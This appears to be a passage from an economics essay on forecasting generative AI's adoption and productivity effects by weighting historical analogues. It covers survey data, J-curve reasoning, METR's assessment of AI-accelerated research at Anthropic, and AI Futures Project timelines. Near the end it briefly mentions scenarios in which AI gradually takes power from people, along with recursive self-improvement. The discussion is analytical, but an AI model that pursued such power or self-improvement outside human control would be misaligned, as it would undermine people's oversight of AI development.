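In the 2024 surveys, respondents were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who answered no skipped the remaining questions. Bick and colleagues report in the journal's online appendix that in August 2025 they randomly assigned respondents to this order or to a new one that asked about use first. The share who said they had heard of generative AI was 79.6 percent with the old order and 88.4 percent with the new one. Among people who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups, so the old order had undercounted users. The researchers suspect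 that some people answered no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

They then gave AI users more weight in the 2024 data, which raised reported use by 5 or 6 points. This makes the comparison fairer, because the 1984 survey had no such filter. The adjustment assumes that the bias was the same a year earlier, which seems reasonable, since 79.4 percent had reported hearing of generative AI in August 2024. In any case, question order cannot explain generative AI's 18-point lead over computers at work in February 2026.

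### A product for devices people already owned

Much of AI's lead may be due to its low cost. A household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in 1996 needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and laptops that people already had, so the comparison is between how quickly people opened a website and how quickly they bought equipment. In 2022, 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access.

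AI's larger lead over computers outside work fits this explanation. In February 2026, the lead was 46 points outside work, where people had to buy their own computers, and 18 points at work, where employers bought them.

Bick and colleagues point out that equal rates of use at work do not imply equal benefits. An employer who bought a PC in 1984 must have expected it to be worth the price, whereas a worker can use a free chatbot that saves only a few minutes. But low costs could also help AI continue to spread quickly.

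A blend should include the cost of getting started as one of its attributes. Goodwin and colleagues measured this as the number of days' work needed to buy the product. A basic chatbot scores zero on that measure, which puts AI at the edge of the convex hull or outside it unless the donor pool includes other free services. Web search and social media might be better donors for the speed of AI's early spread than computers or the internet, although they had far fewer uses.

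The expensive part of adopting AI may also come later. To get large benefits, firms may have to reorganize their work, connect AI to their own data and check its output, and existing phones and networks do little to reduce those costs. Fast adoption in the first three years is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI will spread through the rest of the economy.

### How much people use it

By May 2026, 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys. Other measures of AI's spread give very different results.

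| United States, spring 2026 unless noted | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
| Workers who used it every workday in the past week (November 2025) | 12% |
| Firms that use any kind of AI | 20% |
| Work hours during which people use generative AI | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saves | 2.2% |

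Adoption rates do not measure how much people rely on a technology. In late 2024, 14 percent of those who said they used AI for work had not done so in the previous week. Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that nearly 90 percent of users now use it at least weekly, but only a quarter, or about 15 percent of adults, use it daily. Some users may also go uncounted because people do not always realize that a search summary or a feature in their word processor comes from generative AI.

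Surveys disagree about whether AI use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Gallup and Bick and colleagues find it still rising toward 50 percent, while Hartley and colleagues find that it has fallen. The wording of the questions affects the results. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, from The Common Sense, describes a survey of 23,717 workers in which 50 percent used AI at least a few times a year, but only 28 percent used it a few times a week or more. Someone who uses AI once every few months counts in the first figure but might answer no if asked simply whether they use AI for work. Differences in wording cannot by themselves explain why one series falls while the others rise, so a forecaster should not treat the latest change in any single survey as a trend.

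The figures for hours are rougher because respondents report only how many days they used AI and choose a range for their daily use, such as 15 minutes to an hour. Someone who works 40 hours over five days and chose that range, having used AI on several days but not all, could have used it for anywhere from 1.3 to 10 percent of their work hours. For late 2024 the journal version therefore gives a range of 1 to 7 percent of all work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives single figures, which rose from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

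Surveys of firms produce both the lowest and the highest figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that did. Firm size probably explains much of the difference. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they employ 56 percent of workers but make up only 0.9 percent of firms. The survey behind the 78 percent figure also counted technologies such as robotics, and 54 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used language models.

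In November 2025, the Census Bureau also broadened its question to firms from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The reported rate in manufacturing jumped by 159 percent. A forecaster who joined the old and new series would mistake the change of wording for rapid growth. The rate has since risen only slightly, to 19.8 percent in early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

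Only the simplest of these measures is available for older technologies. The 1984 survey did not cover how often or how long people used computers, so we cannot tell whether workers relied on computers more heavily when computers were equally new than they rely on generative AI now.

### Many tasks, but few of them routine

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that showed each respondent the ten most important tasks for their occupation. Respondents marked the tasks they did and then the ones they used AI for. AI use was highest for data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest for manual work and work that deals directly with people or equipment.

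The researchers describe the pattern as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one occupation out of six. In about two-fifths of tasks, at least 20 percent of the people who do the task use AI for it, and the share does not exceed 70 percent in any task. People who do almost the same work differ greatly in whether they use AI at all.

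Using AI for one task also seems to lead people to use it for others. Experienced users apply it to more tasks, and workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. If people have to learn how to use AI only once, its use could grow quickly without many new users.

This weakens the argument that a blend suits a technology with a mix of uses, because that argument assumes the uses spread independently. A blend could then underestimate adoption in later years, unless the donor technologies' uses reinforced each other about as much.

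### The long wait with electricity and computers

Widespread use does not guarantee an early rise in productivity, meaning output per hour of work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electric power did not sharply raise American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. By then it drove slightly more than half of factory machinery.

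Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Many owners waited to make this change until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

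Productivity growth picked up sooner after the arrival of computers. In the United States, it did so in the mid-1990s, about 14 years after the IBM PC was released. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that output per hour rose by 85 percent in the United States and 29 percent in Europe from 1995 to 2025, and cites earlier research linking the gap to information technology.

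In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a further reason for delay. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training and new ways of working, and official statistics mostly do not count this spending as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning its processes. Its output falls from 100 to 95, so its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. When the redesign is finished, the five return to production and the 100 workers make 110. Measured productivity then rises by 16 percent, although the gain since the start is only 10 percent. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

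The J-curve makes early productivity figures hard to interpret. Weak growth could mean that AI has little value or that firms are still investing in learning how to use it. To tell these apart, a forecaster would need to know how much firms spend on retraining and reorganization.

### Early evidence on AI and productivity

The surveys ask AI users how many extra hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without AI. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the answer rose from 1.6 percent of work hours in 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Bick and colleagues convert such answers into a possible gain in output:

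gain ≈ labor's share of costs × (hours saved ÷ hours worked)

They weight the hours by wages, because an hour saved by a highly paid worker is presumably worth more. For November 2024 this gives a productivity gain of 0.57 × 2.1 percent, or 1.2 percent. If the gain grew in proportion to the time saved, it would now be about 1.6 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year. American productivity has grown about 2 percent a year on average since 1995, with large swings, so a contribution of this size would be hard to see in national figures.

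The estimate assumes that people use the time they save to produce more. They may take a break instead, particularly if their employer does not know that they use AI. The extra work may also pile up at a later stage. A programmer may write code faster with AI, for example, but the code still has to pass review and testing before anyone benefits from it, so measuring output early in the process can overstate the gain.

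*Mind the Gap* also reports that US industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth from 2022 to 2025, relative to their earlier trends. European industries showed a similar link. There was no such link in Europe from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, which is some evidence that the industries using more AI weren't already growing faster. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and employment.

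They warn that the link between AI use and productivity may not be causal, and its size supports that caution. If each 10 points of AI use added 2.9 points to productivity, AI use by 43 percent of workers in early 2026 would have raised productivity by about 12 percent. That is roughly twice the normal U.S. growth over three years. Workers' reported time savings would explain less than a fifth of it. Industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and information services, have probably grown faster for other reasons as well.

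So far, AI seems to save time for many workers, but nobody has shown a large effect on the national economy. Electricity and the PC had not produced a surge in national productivity at the same age either. The delay could be shorter for AI because firms can use it to help redesign their work, and AI companies use it to speed up research on better models.

### Different measures, different donors

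Suppose the donor pool contains only computers and the internet, and a forecaster matches them to AI only on the share of people who use each. The table uses AI's figures for May 2026, when ChatGPT was 3.5 years old, and straight-line estimates for the donors.

| Choice | AI | Computers | Internet | Donor with all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, with the standard start dates | 62% | 21% | 32% | Internet |
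| AI dated from June 2020 | 62% | 28% | 51% | Internet |
| Internet dated from August 1991 | 62% | 21% | under 20% | Computers |
| Daily use of AI, any use of the donors | 15% | 21% | 32% | Computers |

A forecaster who counts the hobbyist computers of 1977 could also start generative AI in June 2020, when OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, an earlier language model, to outside developers, or start the internet in August 1991, when the World Wide Web opened to the public. The last row would suit a forecaster who thinks buying a computer in the 1980s took about as much commitment as using AI every day does now.

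In every row, AI lies outside the range of the two donors, so the standard method gives all the weight to the nearer one. Choosing a different start date or a stricter definition of use therefore moves the internet's weight from 1 to 0, even though nothing about AI has changed.

About 46 percent of people used computers 13 years after the IBM PC. A blend of raw shares that puts all its weight on computers therefore forecasts that about 46 percent of people will use AI in 2035, well below the 62 percent who already use it. To avoid this, the forecaster could apply the donors' later growth to AI's current share, or match AI to the year when each donor had reached the same share. The internet, for example, reached about 60 percent in its seventh year and then took nearly two decades to reach 90 percent.

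Matching on productivity changes which technologies can be in the donor pool. Electricity can be included because David traced its effect on output, but the internet's effect is hard to separate from that of computers. Three and a half years after their start dates, electricity and the PC had both done little for national productivity. If AI has also done little so far, any weighting of the two fits it almost equally well, and we can't tell from early data which is the better guide.

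Every blend of electricity and computers forecasts a small gain for 2035, because neither electricity in 1895 nor computers in 1994 had yet brought their surge in productivity. The two differ a great deal by year 20, which corresponds to 2042 for AI. The productivity boom from computers was well under way in 2001, while the surge from electricity was still about two decades off in 1902.

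## What does a weighted blend for AI look like when it is worked through?

Some writers already combine several comparisons for AI, but in words or in theory. Zeytoon-Nejad treats AI as capital, labor, infrastructure, a general-purpose technology and an emerging economic institution all at once, without dividing it into shares. Hatz describes a more technical combination, in which Stafford and colleagues (2022) model the competition to develop AI. Their model combines the choice between gaining power and risking catastrophe found in nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage found in patent races. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

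Because Stafford and colleagues combined mechanisms, they did not need to decide how much weight nuclear technology should get in a blend for AI. A forecaster using synthetic control has to score every technology on every attribute, since the method combines outcomes.

### Three donors and three attributes

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 1, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

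| | Breadth of use | Ease of copying | Destructive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Internet | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AI | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Best blend | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The internet is the closest single match, so it is a convenient place to start. AI differs from it by 0.1 on breadth, −0.1 on ease of copying and 0.4 on destructive power. Moving all the weight from the internet to nuclear weapons would change the three scores by −0.8, −0.9 and 0.8. The nuclear share that brings the blend closest to AI is

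[(−0.8 × 0.1) + (−0.9 × −0.1) + (0.8 × 0.4)] ÷ (0.8² + 0.9² + 0.8²) = 0.33 ÷ 2.09 = 0.16

The internet gets the other 0.84 and electricity gets nothing. Shifting a tenth of the weight to electricity would raise the blend's breadth by 0.02 but lower its ease of copying by 0.09 and its destructive power by 0.02. The internet is nearly as broad as electricity and much easier to copy, so on these scores electricity adds little, even though it is a popular comparison for AI.

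The blend falls short of AI on all three attributes, so AI lies outside the donors' convex hull. AI is almost as easy to copy as the internet and three times as destructive, and no donor is both that easy to copy and that destructive. If the danger comes from having both traits at once, the attributes interact, and the blend will understate the danger by even more than the gaps in the table indicate.

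Because the match is imperfect, the weights depend on how much each gap counts. They also depend on the scores.

| Choice | Internet | Nuclear weapons | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All squared gaps count equally | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Destructive power counts four times | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Breadth of use counts four times | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| AI scores 0.2 on destructive power | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
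| AI scores 1.0 on destructive power | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons left out | 0.93 | – | 0.07 |

Counting destructive power four times doubles nuclear weapons' share of the blend. The blend's destructive power rises to 0.46, still below AI's 0.6, while its breadth drops to 0.64 and its ease of copying to 0.71. Even a forecaster who thinks AI is as destructive as nuclear weapons would give them less than a third of the weight, because they differ so much from AI in breadth and ease of copying.

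Nuclear weapons have no record of household adoption, so a forecast of it should use the last row, which leaves them out. Entering zero for them would wrongly imply that households could have bought them and mostly didn't. Without them, the forecast closely follows the history of the internet. About 60 percent of Americans used the internet in its seventh year, while hardly any American homes had electric light in 1889, seven years after Edison's power station opened. The blend therefore predicts that about 56 percent of people will use generative AI in late 2029, but 62 percent of working-age Americans already used it in May 2026.

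### An attribute that the donors lack

AI may also differ from all three donors by speeding up its own development. If each donor scores 0.1 on this and AI scores 0.8, every blend of the donors also scores 0.1, so no weights can match AI's score.

The gap is 0.7 whatever weights the forecaster chooses, so the calculation still gives 0.84 and 0.16. But the match is worse, with the sum of squared gaps rising from 0.13 to 0.62. If the forecaster published the weights without the gaps, readers could not tell that the match was worse.

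Augmented synthetic control cannot fix this either, because a regression cannot estimate the effect of a higher score when all the donors have the same score. Adding computers to the pool would help a little, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But estimating the effect would require several donors with different scores, including at least one with a score close to AI's to avoid extrapolating.

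If AI doubled the pace of its own development and the pace then stayed constant, a forecaster could count each year of AI development as two years for the donor technologies, as in the earlier example of Product Y. A pace that kept rising would be harder to handle, because the number of donor years that match one AI year would keep changing.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on this attribute comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an outside evaluator of AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The assessment took eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

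They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

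Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is causing it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Those models are an advance in how people build AI, and other technologies have had similar advances. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but think other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they are also confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration.

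Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The steady acceleration also depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

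If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
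2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each. Two to three times the output with the same computing power then takes four to nine times the work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra suggests that it may now be about ten times.

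Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees with Cotra's figure. Neither figure is very reliable, because Cotra's depends on a simple model and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Counts of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

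Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. A few days before Cotra's November 6 post, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

### Evidence from Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google's own laboratory. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

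The figures on code show how both findings can be true. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than three-quarters of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes need repeated human guidance or contributions. If people have to direct and check most changes, they can remain the bottleneck however quickly AI writes the code.

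Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. On November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the situation changed within weeks or he meant something looser than a measurable change of pace. A remark in an interview deserves less weight than a formal assessment, although Google was assessing itself.

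The evidence justifies giving AI a higher score than any of the donors, but it doesn't justify a precise score. The size of the effect seems to differ between companies, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a single year. The donors' low scores are also guesses, because nobody has measured how much electricity sped up the development of electrical equipment.

### Forecasts from AI's own record

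The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on this kind of evidence rather than on older technologies. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario based on extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback, Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and earlier successful forecasts.

The group's later methods are more formal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up and estimated how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if programmers work three times as fast with AI, the remainder is 2. If the remainder doubles every six months, it will be 8 after a year, and programmers will work nine times as fast.

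In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecasts in response to METR's assessment. It estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI gives roughly the same figure, since four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The update then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human ones working without AI.

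| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
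| Simulate many futures and keep those with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All of them now think that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others in the industry expect somewhat later dates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

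The last method in the table resembles analogue forecasting from a library of climate simulations. Those simulations follow known physical laws, while the AI Futures Project's model depends on assumptions about how research works. In August, even the version of the model with the fastest progress assigned a probability below 4 percent to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters therefore had to draw on futures they had considered very unlikely, and they are still working out why the model was wrong.

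The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use the same year of data from the same company. If METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, most of the dates would move later. The forecasts have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in the August update but a great deal in the November one.

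Still, this approach uses the one kind of evidence that a blend of old technologies has to leave out. Electricity and the internet have no equivalent of a superhuman researcher, so their histories cannot confirm or contradict the date this approach predicts for one. Those histories are better evidence about what happens once a capability exists and people have to put it to use.

### What the argument over analogies is about

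Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology mostly concerns this second stage. They expect people and organizations to adapt slowly, as factories did with electricity, even if AI's abilities improve quickly. Someone who shares their view might score AI's destructive power near the internet's 0.2, which would remove nuclear weapons from the blend. That person would probably also give AI a low score for speeding up its own development.

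*Superintelligence Strategy* supports much higher scores on both. It also compares the chips needed for AI with uranium, which introduces another attribute, dependence on a scarce physical input. Suppose nuclear weapons score 1.0 on this, AI 0.7, electricity 0.2 and the internet 0.1. Adding it to the original three attributes raises the nuclear share from 0.16 to 0.30. Someone who finds the nuclear comparison convincing can therefore raise the nuclear share without changing any scores, just by adding the attributes that convinced them.

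The disagreement is therefore about which attributes matter and how AI scores on them. Writing the numbers down makes this easier to see but cannot settle it. Settling it would take evidence from past technologies about which attributes predict the outcome, and three donors are far too few to provide that.

Many uses of the nuclear analogy do not require a blend. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. This might work even if AI had little else in common with nuclear weapons, because it depends on whether rivals can detect and damage each other's projects. Whether they can is a question about today's data centers rather than AI's average similarity to nuclear weapons.

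The critics of the nuclear comparison whom Hatz surveys also point to disagreement about the risks and to AI's fast and uncertain development. Hatz replies that such differences can be informative. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in the review concludes that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. In another, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and argues that AI companies should not count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work.

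A forecaster who wants to learn from such differences has to set the weights aside and study the history.

The historian Tooze's objection to comforting analogies also applies to composites, since adding precedents does not help if none of them prepares people for what is new. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different problem. It criticizes scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people who hardly resist, and argues that societies react to a technology according to how they interpret it, sometimes before it arrives. A bank can fail because customers expect it to. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could lead to protests, bans or a rush to invest, any of which could change the outcome.

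Jedlička uses historical analogies to find recurring patterns, without expecting AI to repeat any one precedent. The objection is serious for a numerical blend because the donors' records reflect how people reacted to each technology at the time. The adoption curve for electricity reflects the choices of American cities and companies around 1900, and the weights carry the effects of those choices into the AI forecast. Forecasts based on AI's own trends have the same weakness. If governments imposed a pause in response to the November forecasts, the forecasts would be wrong, though they explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown.

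### Questions narrow enough for a blend

A blend is more useful when every donor has a record of the outcome, when AI falls within the donors' range on the attributes that matter for that outcome, and when the answer depends little on how fast AI improves itself. The choice of donors should depend on the question, so a forecast of office software should leave out nuclear weapons, and a forecast about treaties would gain little from including the internet.

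One question that suits a weighted blend is how quickly AI use will spread from rich countries to poor ones. Mobile phones, computers and the internet all have national records, and income, electricity supply and the cost of a connection can be measured in advance. AI needs much of the same equipment as the internet, so it is less likely to fall outside the range of the donor technologies.

Another is how long it will take for AI to produce a surge in national productivity. Electricity took about 40 years and the personal computer about 14. Suppose the delay depends on how much of a workplace has to change, and that electricity scores 0.9 on this, computers 0.4 and AI 0.5. Weights of 0.2 on electricity and 0.8 on computers match AI exactly and give

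0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 14 = 19 years

Counting from the release of ChatGPT, the surge would come around 2042. If AI scored 0.7 instead, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the surge would come after 30 years, around 2052. With two donors and one attribute, any score between 0.4 and 0.9 gives an exact match, so the match is no evidence that either date is right.

This forecast also assumes that AI does not speed up the reorganization. A forecaster who doubts that could treat the forecast as one part of a mixture. For example, someone who sees a 50 percent chance that AI will outperform experts at nearly everything before 2028 might put half the probability on a much earlier surge and apply the blend only to the other half. This would use both the November forecasts and the history of electricity without averaging 2027 with 2042.

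Treaties are a poor subject for a blend. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb test, and a forecaster could average that gap with similar ones for chemical and biological weapons. But one of the studies that Hatz reviews argues that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If so, the technology's age had little effect on the date, and a forecaster would do better to look for signs that the United States and China see a shared interest in restraint.
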